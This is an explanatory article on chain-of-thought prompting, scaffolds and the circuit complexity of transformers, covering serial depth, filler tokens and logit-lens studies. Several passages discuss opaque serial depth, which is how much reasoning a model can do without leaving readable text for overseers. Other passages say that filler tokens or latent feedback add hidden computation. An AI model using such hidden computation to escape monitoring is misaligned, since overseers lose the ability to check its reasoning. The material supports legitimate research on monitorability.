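# Chain-of-Thought Prompting and Prompt Decomposition: What the Model Computes and What the Scaffold and Its Designer Supply

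## Prompts, written steps and scaffolds, and three ways to measure work

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Prompt decomposition splits a problem into smaller questions and gives them to the model one at a time. With either technique, a model often solves problems that it fails when it has to answer at once, even though the model itself is unchanged. In the best-known early case, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues gave eight worked examples to PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). PaLM then reached the highest accuracy reported until then on GSM8K, a collection of math word problems, beating a version of GPT-3 that had extra training for the task and a separate checker for its answers.

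So something besides the model's parameters made the difference. It could be the text the model wrote, the examples in the prompt, a program that passes questions back and forth, or the person who came up with the method. Dividing the credit among them is hard, mostly because "work" can mean several things here.

### The parts of the system

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The prompt is the text someone gives it. To produce each token, the model runs the text through a stack of layers once, which is called a forward pass. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how a transformer, the standard design, repeats this process to generate text. The last layer predicts the next token, the model adds that token to the end of the text, and the longer text goes through the layers again. The loop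 ends when the model produces a special end token.

The number of layers is the same for every token, however hard the question. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, suggested that models of the time did badly at long sums partly because they had to finish the whole calculation in one forward pass through those layers. But a model can read what it has already written, including a chain of thought, which is a set of intermediate steps it writes before its answer.

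A sub-prompt is a separate call to the model that asks for one piece of a larger problem. A model on its own has "no memory between calls, and no loop", according to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), so something else has to send these calls and carry the answers from one to the next. The prompts, program and tools that do this make up the scaffold, which many people call the "harness". Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, prefers to use "scaffold" for the instructions and "harness" for the loop that calls the model, but concedes that usage varies. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms and adds that testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together. For dividing credit, it is useful to define the scaffold broadly, as everything around the model that determines what input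 it gets, when it runs and what happens to its output.

In 2021 Nye and colleagues trained models to write long addition into a "scratchpad", carry by carry. They also tried scratchpads on polynomials, where four worked examples in the prompt raised the accuracy of a model with 137 billion parameters from 8.8% to 20.1%. In 2022 Wei and colleagues extended the idea to word problems and common-sense questions and named it chain of thought. Decomposition prompting appeared the same year. In least-to-most prompting, one prompt produces sub-questions from the easiest to the hardest and a second prompt answers them in turn. *Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) uses a controller program to send each sub-question to its own prompt or to ordinary software. From 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1, developers used reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which write long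 chains without being asked. In 2025 and 2026 attention moved to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which edit files and run programs over many steps inside a scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) lists six functions of such a scaffold, from choosing what the model observes to checking its results, and reports that developers now train some of these behaviours into the models.

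### One small problem, solved four ways

Arithmetic modulo 11 keeps only the remainder after division by 11, so every result is a whole number from 0 to 10. Theorists like this kind of arithmetic because each number can be a single token. Feng and colleagues used it for their proofs, and *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) used the modulo-11 version for an experiment. To work out (3+4)×5−9 modulo 11 by hand, we first add 3 and 4 to get 7. Then 7×5 is 35, which leaves a remainder of 2. Finally, 2−9 is −7, and adding 11 gives 4.

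In the direct run, the prompt asks for the number and nothing else, and the model writes 4.

In the own-steps run, the prompt contains an instruction to work step by step but doesn't show how. The model writes "7×5−9=2−9=4" and then its end token. At each step it performs one operation and copies the rest of the expression, which is the format Feng and colleagues use.

In the hand-fed run, the model never receives the original expression. A person types "3+4 modulo 11?" and reads 7, then types "7×5 modulo 11?" and reads 2, then types "2−9 modulo 11?" and reads 4.

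In the parser run, a designer writes a short program beforehand. The program finds the leftmost operation that is ready to compute, sends it to the model as a sub-prompt, replaces the operation with the reply, and repeats until a single number remains.

| Run | Who does the arithmetic | Who chooses the order | Who carries the intermediate values | Who decides to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Model | Model, if its layers follow an order at all | Model, in its internal activations | The prompt's author, who asked for a bare number |
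| Own steps | Model | Model | Model, in the text it writes | Model, with its end token |
| Hand-fed | Model | Person | Person | Person |
| Parser | Model | Program, by the designer's rule | Program, in its variables | Program, when one number remains |

The model does the arithmetic in every row, and the answer is always 4, so a reader could not tell the runs apart from the final answers alone.

*On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought (2026)* formalizes the split between the second and third columns. It defines a chain rule, which forms each new question from the earlier answers, and a separate function that answers the questions. Its example is multiplying a one-digit number by a two-digit number. For 6×47, the chain rule produces the questions 6×4, 24×10, 6×7 and 240+42, in that order. A model trained only on one-digit products, multiplication by ten and addition could answer all four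 and reach 282. The mathematics is the same whether the rule is in the model, in a person's notes or in a program.

Real systems don't divide the work as cleanly as the table does. If the own-steps prompt had contained worked examples that always simplify from the left, whoever wrote them would deserve some of the credit for the order. In Khot and colleagues' system, a controller program runs the loop, carries the values, and halts when the end-of-questions marker appears. But the model writes each sub-question and the marker, so it chooses the order and the stopping point.

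### Operations performed

The most literal measure of work is a count of arithmetic operations. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it generates. A forward pass consists mostly of multiplying numbers by parameters and summing the products, so each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives this layer by layer, and *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) uses the figure to estimate the cost of running models. The rule leaves out the operations that compare tokens with one another, which for a large model outnumber the rest only in texts of roughly 64,000 tokens or more.

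Only active parameters count toward the computation for each token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. DeepSeek V3 has about 700 billion parameters, but only about 37 billion are active for any one token, as Reiner Pope explained on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

Operations are easy to count for Meta's Llama 2 70B because all of its 70 billion parameters are active. Each generated token takes about 140 billion operations. If every number and symbol is one token, and we ignore end tokens and the computation needed to read the prompts, the direct run takes 140 billion operations. The own-steps run generates eleven tokens and takes 1.54 trillion. The hand-fed and parser runs generate three tokens each and take 420 billion each. Most of the extra computation in the own-steps run goes to copying, since only three of its eleven tokens (7, 2 and the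 final 4) are new results.

The parser program needs perhaps a few dozen machine operations to scan nine characters and substitute three replies. Even if it needed a thousand, the model would still use more than 400 million times as many. By this measure, the model does practically all the work in every run, and the person's work in the hand-fed run isn't counted.

That verdict is a reason to doubt the measure. If the parser program did the arithmetic itself instead of calling the model, it would finish the job with three operations and three remainders. The count records how much work a system did, which can be far more than the task required.

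### Serial depth

Serial depth is the number of operations that must happen one after another because each needs the result of the one before. It can be smaller than the total number of operations. The expression (3+4)×(5−9) contains three operations but has a depth of two, since both brackets can be worked out at the same time. The expression (3+4)×5−9, evaluated in the usual order, has a depth of three because the multiplication needs the sum and the subtraction needs the product.

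Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, apply the idea to whole models. They treat the network as a circuit of elementary operations, each on at most two numbers, and look for the longest path that passes through no readable token. Adding *n* numbers contributes only about log₂ *n* to the path, because pairs can be added in parallel. For Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum input lengths, the longest path within one forward pass is at most 4,490 operations in the 1-billion-parameter version and 11,662 in the 27-billion one. The larger model performs about 27 times as many operations per token, but its depth bound is only 2.6 times as high. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, find that depth under their version of the measure has risen slowly in open-weight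 models. They also quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the company's current frontier models are within a factor of two of GPT-4.

A few thousand operations in a row leave plenty of room for three steps of arithmetic, so the direct run is perfectly possible. Longer expressions are another matter, and Feng and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption of complexity theory, that sufficiently long ones defeat any transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size that answers at once. Writing changes the arithmetic of depth because each new token goes back in at the bottom of the stack. Llama 2 70B has 80 layers, which gives these figures:

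| Run | Operations by the model | Layers passed in sequence | Steps of the problem that one pass must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 140 billion | 80 | 3 |
| Own steps | 1.54 trillion | 880 | 1 |
| Hand-fed | 420 billion | 240 | 1 |
| Parser | 420 billion | 240 | 1 |

The last column is the most informative. In the direct run, the layers have to fit all three steps into a single pass. In the other runs, one step per pass is enough, and something outside the layers connects the passes: the model's own text, the person's typing, or the program's substitution. Without the program, the parser run would be three unrelated questions, each of depth one. The model's layers answer each question, but the program makes both of the connections that combine them into one deeper calculation.

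### Decision ownership

Decision ownership describes which part of the system makes a given choice, such as what to do next, what to remember or when to stop. Every column after the arithmetic in the first table covers it. The model makes all three choices in the own-steps run and none in the parser run.

Swapping the model for another that is equally good at one-digit arithmetic gives a rough test of ownership. The parser run would have the same sub-prompts in the same order. The own-steps run might change, because the new model could skip a step, take different steps or ramble. Ownership can also trace back to a person. The hand-feeder made choices for one expression, while the parser's designer made them once for every expression the parser receives.

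In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) found a published benchmark task that resembled the parser run. The task was to collect pages of trade records from a mock data service that injects faults and duplicates, then clean the records and submit them. The standard scaffold handled the retries, paging, removal of duplicates and submission, so the models never made the decisions that the task was meant to test. Claude and Kimi, models from unrelated companies, both averaged 97.5 points, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The scoring program also contributed to the near-tie, because it graded the form of a submission and never compared the records with the true ones.

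### Different workers for the same run

The model does the work in the own-steps run by all three measures. The measures differ for the parser run. The model does almost all the work by operation count, but the program and its designer do it by decision ownership. Serial depth is divided, with the model supplying the layers and the program supplying the joins. All three results are valid, so who solved the problem in this run depends on which kind of work is meant.

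Gai and colleagues trained a small transformer, with three layers and about 2.5 million parameters, on modulo-11 expressions with 20 operators. In training it saw only the first part of each chain of steps. When these partial chains were short, the transformer had poor accuracy working alone. Inside a scaffold, its accuracy stayed high no matter how short they were. At each step, the scaffold drew 16 candidate next steps from the transformer, and an oracle, a checker with access to the true chain, picked a correct one. If all 16 were wrong, the scaffold went back a step and tried again.

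Counted by operations, the transformer did nearly all of this work. But the oracle chose every step, and it had the right answer from the start. That is reasonable for Gai and colleagues' purpose, which was to learn when a model can absorb what a scaffold does for it. As evidence about the transformer's own arithmetic, the high score shows only that at least one of sixteen tries at a step was usually right, with some backtracking allowed.

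The right measure depends on the question. The operation count suits someone who pays for the electricity. Brown-Cohen and colleagues care about serial depth because they want to know how much reasoning a model can do without leaving readable text for an overseer to check. A buyer who wonders whether the model would still work well in a different scaffold needs to know which decisions the model was making, which neither the operation count nor serial depth shows.

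## What a model can compute before it writes anything

In the direct run of the modulo-11 problem, the model did three steps of arithmetic in one forward pass. How many more it could do in one pass depends on how a transformer arranges its computation.

For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers, and each layer in turn updates these lists. The layer's attention part adds information from earlier tokens' lists to each list, and its feed-forward part then transforms each list separately. Because a layer processes all the tokens at once, a text of a thousand tokens gets about a thousand times as much processing as a single token, without needing more steps in sequence.

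Within a forward pass, results move only from lower layers to higher ones. If the model computes 3+4 in layer 30, it has to multiply by 5 in a higher layer, because nothing carries the 7 back to layer 1. A longer text therefore lets the model do more computation in parallel, but hardly any more in sequence.

### Constant-depth circuits

Complexity theorists describe this kind of computation with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that pass signals in one direction. A threshold gate outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a set value and 0 otherwise, so a single gate can check whether most of its inputs are 1, even if it has thousands of them. The class TC0 contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed as the input gets longer and the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or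 cube.

Transformers whose numbers have limited precision fit this description because they have a fixed number of layers, and each layer consists mostly of weighted sums, which threshold circuits can compute in a constant number of steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a series of proofs that one pass is limited to constant or logarithmic depth, depending on their assumptions. Where the constant-depth version applies, no transformer can be trained to solve a problem outside TC0 in one pass at every input length.

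It is hard to show that any familiar problem lies outside TC0. The usual candidates come from a class called NC1, whose circuits use two-input gates and have a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. NC1 contains every problem in TC0, and most theorists think it also contains others. Feng and colleagues' proof that a transformer that answers at once cannot evaluate long arithmetic expressions depends on this conjecture, TC0 ≠ NC1. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) also bases a hardness result on the gap between constant and logarithmic depth. It lists another candidate, which is combining a long series of operations from certain mathematical groups. One example is following five cups through a list of shuffles and giving their final order. If the conjecture holds, no transformer of fixed depth can do this in one pass for lists of every length.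 Constant depth is enough for four cups because shuffles of four objects have a simpler structure that a circuit can exploit.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also mention a conjecture that some problems an ordinary computer solves quickly, such as planning a series of actions with uncertain results, need more than logarithmic depth. If this is right, a network of limited depth probably could not do much planning in a single pass.

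Both conjectures still appear to be open, although many old questions in complexity theory were answered in 2026. In June, *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) called strong lower bounds against TC0 a central open problem and noted that none are known even for threshold circuits of depth three. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists results from an internal OpenAI model up to 7 October. None of its 40 headings in theoretical computer science is a separation of TC0 from NC1. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about circuits that add and multiply. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that such circuits could be much weaker than ordinary ones, and that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes.

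One widely used conjecture, the exponential-time hypothesis, turned out to be false. It held that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes exponential time to solve, but in October OpenAI published a faster algorithm. Fortnow pointed out in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers had derived many other hardness results from the hypothesis. Its failure has no direct bearing on TC0, but it makes wide belief in a conjecture somewhat weaker evidence that the conjecture is true.

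Even if TC0 ≠ NC1 is true, it concerns inputs of unlimited length. A model could follow the cups by combining neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. Twenty rounds would cover more than a million shuffles, and Llama 2 70B has 80 layers. So the theorem can't explain why a particular model fails after thirty shuffles. The model may never have learned the pairing method, or may carry it out badly. To compare particular models, we need a measure that gives each one a number.

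### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' opaque serial depth is such a measure. They start with the depth of a network, which they define as a minimum over circuits:

Depth of a network = the smallest possible length of the longest path, among all circuits of reasonable size that compute the same function.

Because depth is defined as a minimum, it is a property of the function and doesn't depend on how someone programmed the function or what they called a layer. "Reasonable size" means polynomial in the number of parameters. Without that restriction, a huge lookup table could compute any function at low depth. A gate may combine two numbers or apply a well-behaved function to one.

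Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between points that count as interpretable, normally the input and output tokens.

A small network shows how the counting works. It has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Every hidden unit ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies the ReLU, which takes 2 steps.
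- In the second, each unit multiplies four values by weights (1 step), adds the four products in pairs (2 steps) and applies the ReLU (1 step), which takes 4 steps.
- The output multiplies four values by weights (1 step) and adds them in pairs (2 steps), which takes 3 steps.

The total depth is 9. If each hidden layer had 1,024 units instead of four, there would be 65,536 times as many weights between them. But each of the two sums would take ten steps instead of two, so the depth would rise only to 25.

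The same reasoning gives the formula for a transformer. Let L be the number of layers, D the length of each token's list of numbers, and T the number of tokens. Sums over the list contribute log D to the depth of a layer, and attention contributes log T because it sums over tokens. One pass therefore has depth O(L(log T + log D)), where the O means that the formula leaves out constant factors. For the Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out the constants by hand:

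| Model | Upper bound on depth for T tokens | Bound at the maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 steps to the smallest model's bound and 20 to the largest's.

These are upper bounds because finding the shallowest equivalent circuit is usually intractable. The same researchers wrote a program to automate the calculation, and its results are about 28% higher than theirs. They also ran it on a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters and got 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They concluded that mixture-of-experts designs probably have lower depth. But some of the difference must come from the number of layers, since their mixture-of-experts model had 28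 and Gemma 3 12B has 48.

Whoever applies the definition must decide which points count as interpretable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking either whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the information at a given point, or whether training shaped that point to imitate human writing.

In November 2026 Sheffield and colleagues proposed an alternative that fixes this choice. They want AI companies to report the depth of their models, which requires a rule that people can apply before training starts, using only the design and training plan. Under their rule, tokens count as a readable bottleneck if the model first learned to produce them by imitating text, code or other media that people understand. Developers must also not have added new outputs without a meaning people understand, or altered the model to treat its tokens as another kind of data. Ordinary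 reinforcement learning doesn't affect the result, even when it garbles the chain of thought. This limitation comes from applying the rule in advance, and Sheffield and colleagues offer the measure as a complement to direct tests of whether overseers can follow the written reasoning.

They also changed the circuits. Their gates can compute any function of two 32-bit values, and they cap the circuit at 10²⁶ gates, because "polynomial" has no definite meaning for a single network. For a standard transformer the depth is then roughly

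L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17),

with the logarithms rounded up. Llama 2 70B has lists of 8,192 numbers and a maximum text of 4,096 tokens, so its depth is about 80 × (52 + 12 + 17) = 6,480. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight chain-of-thought model above 17,000.

Some experimental models could compute far more before writing anything, because they feed their final list of numbers straight back into the first layer without turning it into a token. A hundred such steps would multiply Llama's depth by a hundred, to about 648,000, without producing any text for an overseer to read. A looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times per token, also gains depth with each loop.

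For standard models the bound is in the thousands of steps, but each step is tiny. Each layer of Llama accounts for about 81 of its 6,480 steps, and most of those are rounds of adding numbers in pairs. Nobody can convert this count into a number of reasoning steps, so the remaining evidence has to come from asking models questions and having them answer without writing out any reasoning first.

### Answering at once

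In 2025 and 2026 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt tested recent models this way on mathematics and on multi-hop questions, in which the answer to one part is needed to look up the next. Gemini 3 Pro answered 18% of three-hop questions correctly, according to Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*. They ran their own tests on two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, with four kinds of question:

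- One-fact addition: "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?"
- Two-fact addition: the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon.
- Letter position: recall which city is the capital of Haryana, a state in India, and give the final letter of its name.
- Systems of equations: for example, if ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?

DeepSeek V3 got 54% of the one-fact additions right but only 21% of the two-fact ones. The second fact gives the model another lookup to get wrong. Serial depth doesn't explain the drop, because the model can look up both facts at the same time before adding them.

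In other cases, a model does seem to run out of layers. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran and colleagues, 2024, summarised by Brauer and colleagues) traced two-hop questions through a model's layers. The model found the first answer in the early layers and worked on the second hop in later ones. Copying a state from a late layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of the model's wrong answers. We would expect this if the first answer often arrived with too few layers left to use it.

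### Filler tokens

Filler tokens are meaningless tokens, such as dots, placed between the question and the answer. They give the model more positions to compute in but no reasoning steps to read, so they are a good test of whether longer text helps by itself.

Early results suggested that models needed special training to benefit from filler tokens. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced a chain of thought with a row of periods and found no benefit. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed in 2024 that small transformers could learn to use filler, but only after training on written solutions to the task whose steps could be computed in parallel. Goyal and colleagues improved results on several benchmarks by including special pause tokens from the start of training, but had mixed results when they added the tokens only at a later stage.

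Greenblatt found that recent models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, benefit from filler tokens without being trained to use them. Placing the numbers 1 to 300 between the question and the answer raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%. Repeating the problem also helped in mathematics. Like filler tokens, the tokens in the second copy come after the whole problem and can draw on all of it.

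Brauer and colleagues found the same effect in the open-weight models in July 2026, which allowed them to look inside. They added dots, numbers or letters of the alphabet after each question. These are the accuracies without filler and with it:

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | 54% → 72% | |
| Two-fact addition | 21.1% → 24.1% | 27.3% → 35.6% |
| Letter position | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
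| Systems of equations | 31.1% → 61.0% | 18.4% → 36.4% |

Dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well as filler. Scrambled numbers or letters scored about ten points lower on one-fact addition, perhaps because an irregular sequence distracts the model. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as expected, since the computation at each token can use only the text up to that point. Not every large model benefits from filler. Qwen 3 480B improved slightly on letter positions but not on addition.

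The dots contain no information about the problem, so whoever puts them in the prompt contributes only extra room for computation. The model can even supply that room itself. Brauer and colleagues showed Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, some examples with filler and told it not to reason in words. It produced its own filler in 71% of attempts. On those questions, its accuracy on systems of equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with a count to 25.

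#### Reading the dots

Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to find out what the model computes at the dots. This method applies the model's final output step to a state from the middle of the network and shows which tokens that state makes most likely. In two-fact addition, the first fact appeared at the first few dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 answered wrongly, both atomic numbers still appeared but their sum did not, so the model had recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

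For the equations, the key value is the middle one. In the example above, the model has to go from 51 to 102, 81, 243 and finally 164, so the middle value is da = 81. In 82.1% of 1,824 correctly answered questions, the middle value was among the two strongest numbers at the dots. The prompts used nonsense names and random numbers, so the value could not have been guessed from context.

The results for other tasks need more careful interpretation. In two-fact addition on DeepSeek V3, the two facts were the top two numbers in only 35.2% of cases. Claude Sonnet, given a list of the 50 strongest tokens, identified both facts in 82.3%. But its rate fell to 36.4% when Brauer and colleagues removed everything but the numbers from the list, because it had been using words such as the names of elements to pick out the right numbers.

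A readable value could still be a by-product that the model never uses. As a model reads a text, it stores numbers for each position, and later positions draw on them. To test whether the model uses the value, Brauer and colleagues replaced the numbers stored at 100 dots in one question with those from another question, the donor. They did this for 409 pairs of equation problems with the same arithmetic but different middle values.

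After the transplant, the donor's answer rose from 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. The model's answer changed in 34.7% of cases, but it gave the donor's answer in only 6.4%, so most of the changed answers matched neither the original nor the donor's. The states at the dots clearly affect the result, but they don't determine it on their own. The model could still read the original question, which made up the rest of the prompt.

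Transplants in two-fact addition were more precise. With 50 dots, replacing the whole filler region moved the donor's answer up 70 places. Replacing only the 12 positions where the lens found the first fact moved it up 65, and replacing the other 41 moved it up 12. The model uses the fact mainly at the positions where the lens finds it.

#### More room, the same number of layers

Filler tokens such as dots add positions to every layer but don't add any layers. A state at the fiftieth dot in layer 20 can draw on all the earlier positions, but only on what they had computed by layer 19. The dots also can't carry a result back to the first layer. When Kimi K2.5 writes its own dots, each one is fed back in at the first layer, but it is the same dot whatever the model has computed.

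Logit-lens results fit this account. Brauer and colleagues compared 500 systems of equations with no filler, with 25 dots, and with written steps. Without filler, the values of the chain appeared one after another in successively higher layers at the answer position. With dots, they appeared in the same layer order but were spread over many positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The comparison is visual and covers a single task, and Brauer and colleagues don't claim it proves that filler and written steps use different algorithms.

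The equations have to be solved in order, but the chain from 51 to 164 has only four operations, and DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers. The model probably had enough depth but too few positions in which to find the variables, do the arithmetic and hold the results, which would explain why extra width helps so much. A wrong answer in one pass is therefore weak evidence that a problem is too deep for the model.

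Filler could add little depth, as the formula for Llama 2 70B shows. Appending 128 dots to a prompt of 128 tokens adds about 18 trillion operations but raises the depth bound only from 6,080 to 6,160, because attention now has twice as many tokens to sum over. A transformer with filler also stays in TC0 as long as the number of dots grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, since the class already allows that many gates. If the model instead wrote down the 81 and read it back, the next pass could start from that number at layer 1 and use all 80 layers to continue the calculation.

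## How writing steps adds serial computation

The model can send a result from its last layers back to the first only by writing a token, which the next forward pass can build on. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as resetting the depth of the result to zero.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, define the loop with two equations. Let x be the input and f the function that one forward pass computes, which takes a text and returns its next token. Then

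f⁰(x) = x

fᵏ⁺¹(x) = fᵏ(x) · f(fᵏ(x)),

where the dot joins two texts end to end. The function f stays the same at every step, and only the text grows.

Each written token passes little information to later steps. A token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits, while Llama 2 70B represents each token internally as a list of 8,192 numbers.

### Following five cups

Five cups stand in the order ABCDE, and the model has to say where they end up after these shuffles:

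1. Swap the first two cups.
2. Move the first cup to the end.
3. Swap the second and fourth cups.
4. Move the first cup to third place.

A model that writes steps can give the new order after each shuffle: BACDE, ACDEB, AEDCB, EDACB. Mathematicians call these orders running products because each one combines all the shuffles so far.

Five cups have 120 possible orders, so each order could be a single token. To write the next order, the model needs the current one, which it has just written, and the next shuffle, which attention can fetch from the input. A table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries covers every combination of order and shuffle, and the feed-forward part of a layer can store it. Apart from finding the next shuffle in the list, the work in each pass is the same for a million shuffles as for four.

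Without written steps, even a model that combines the shuffles in pairs has to fit more rounds into one pass as the list gets longer. For a model with four layers, the two methods compare as follows:

| Shuffles in the list | Rounds of pairing to fit into one pass of 4 layers | Passes with written steps | Layers in sequence with written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 8 | 32 |
| 128 | 7 | 128 | 512 |
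| 1,024 | 10 | 1,024 | 4,096 |

Writing out the steps takes 1,024 products in a row, compared with ten rounds for pairing, but each pass has to compute at most one product.

Some long lists don't need written steps. When adding numbers modulo 7, their order makes no difference, so one pass can count how often each number appears. The order of shuffles does matter when tracking five cups, and this problem is as hard as any in NC1. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that every problem in that class can be written as a list of five-cup shuffles. A constant-depth circuit that tracked the cups could therefore solve every problem in NC1, which would contradict the conjecture TC0 ≠ NC1.

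### How much each number of steps adds

Merrill and Sabharwal worked out what a transformer can solve when the number of written steps grows at different rates with the length of the input, n:

| Written steps | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic in n | Only problems that need very little memory, so at most slightly more than with no steps |
| Linear in n | Everything a finite automaton can do |
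| Quadratic in n | Also whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the class P, the problems an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time |

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads its input once from start to finish. The cup problem is an example with 120 states. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) notes that transformers can simulate any Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, if there is no limit on the number of steps.

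The main result in symbols is

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ SPACE(t(n) + log n).

CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) written steps. TIME and SPACE are the sets of problems that a Turing machine can solve within the given time or memory, up to a constant factor.

To prove the left side, Merrill and Sabharwal built a transformer that writes one token for each step of a Turing machine. The token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. Attention adds up the moves to find the machine's current position, then retrieves the last symbol written there. The right side holds because a computer can simulate the transformer using only enough memory to hold the written tokens and a little working space. If the transformer writes few tokens, the computer needs little memory, which limits what the transformer can solve. A similar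 bound on time completes the result for P.

Both sides assume that the precision of the model's numbers grows with the logarithm of the total length. The left side also needs a slightly unusual transformer:

- Each attention head divides its attention equally among the best-matching positions and ignores the rest.
- Each position can see the positions before it but not itself.
- Each layer can select part of its input before normalising it, which standard designs don't allow.

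The limits on the right hold with or without these changes, so they apply to more standard designs than the constructions do.

Li and colleagues proved a result that shows the role of each written token even more directly:

SIZE[T(n)] ⊆ CoT[T(n), log n, 1].

If a circuit with T gates solves a problem, a transformer can solve it by writing about T tokens, one for each gate, however deep the circuit is. For example, suppose a circuit computes "second input AND NOT first input" and the inputs are 0 and 1. The model writes 1 for the NOT gate, then reads that 1 back and writes another 1 for the AND gate. The list of numbers representing each token grows in length with log n, where n is the input length, while the numerical precision stays constant.

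In this construction, the model gets the type of the next gate and the locations of its inputs from its position encodings, the numbers that mark each token's place in the sequence. The circuit's wiring is therefore part of the model, and the text contains only the gates' outputs. The theorem also allows a different model for every input length, so it doesn't show that one set of weights works at all lengths.

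Li and colleagues also showed why a logarithmic number of steps adds nothing in their setting. If a model writes ten tokens, each 0 or 1, there are only 1,024 possible chains. A circuit can check all of them at once and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. With a thousand tokens there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible chains, which is too many to check this way. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) points out that any problem outside TC0 therefore needs more than logarithmically many steps.

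Precision affects these results because a model that uses low-precision numbers can't count long inputs exactly. Llama 2 uses the BF16 number format, which has no value between 256 and 258, so the model can't spread its attention exactly evenly over 257 tokens. Li and colleagues proved that a single pass at constant precision can't tell whether a long string contains an odd or even number of ones.

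Feng and colleagues proved that a transformer with five layers and five attention heads per layer can write the full working for every arithmetic expression modulo a prime up to any chosen length, and that its width doesn't need to grow with that length. For systems of linear equations, four layers are enough. A small model that writes out its working can therefore solve problems that a much larger one can't answer directly, provided that TC0 ≠ NC1.

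They also covered dynamic programming, which solves a problem by filling in a table of answers to smaller problems. One example is edit distance, the lowest cost of turning one string into another by inserting, deleting and replacing characters. For two strings of 20 characters, the table has 21 × 21 = 441 entries, each of which depends on at most three earlier ones. A transformer of constant size can write the entries in order. The theorem assumes that the table's size is polynomial, that each entry depends on a fixed number of inputs and earlier entries, and that small networks can approximate the rules. In the proof, the transformer feeds back whole lists of numbers instead of ordinary tokens, so this result is further from real language models than the one on arithmetic.

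### Small transformers with and without steps

Feng and colleagues trained small transformers on a million examples for each task and difficulty level, with either written steps or only the answers. Three-layer models that wrote out their steps were nearly perfect at arithmetic, linear equations, edit distance and finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. Models that answered directly mostly scored below 60% accuracy, even with five layers. A correct written solution to equations with five variables was about 500 tokens long.

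The expressions in the arithmetic test had only four to six operators, so the theorem about very long expressions can't by itself explain why the direct models failed. Those models may have been harder to train because their training data contained only final answers, without the intermediate results that written steps include.

Li and colleagues distinguished between these explanations with a third kind of training. They taught some models to predict the running product at each position in the input, using the same intermediate results as the models that wrote steps, but didn't let them read their predictions back. On permutations of five objects, the models that couldn't read their predictions back mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing a number from 1 to 5, while the models that wrote steps solved the task. On addition modulo 7, models with few layers did well at moderate lengths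 even without reading their predictions back, as the theory predicts.
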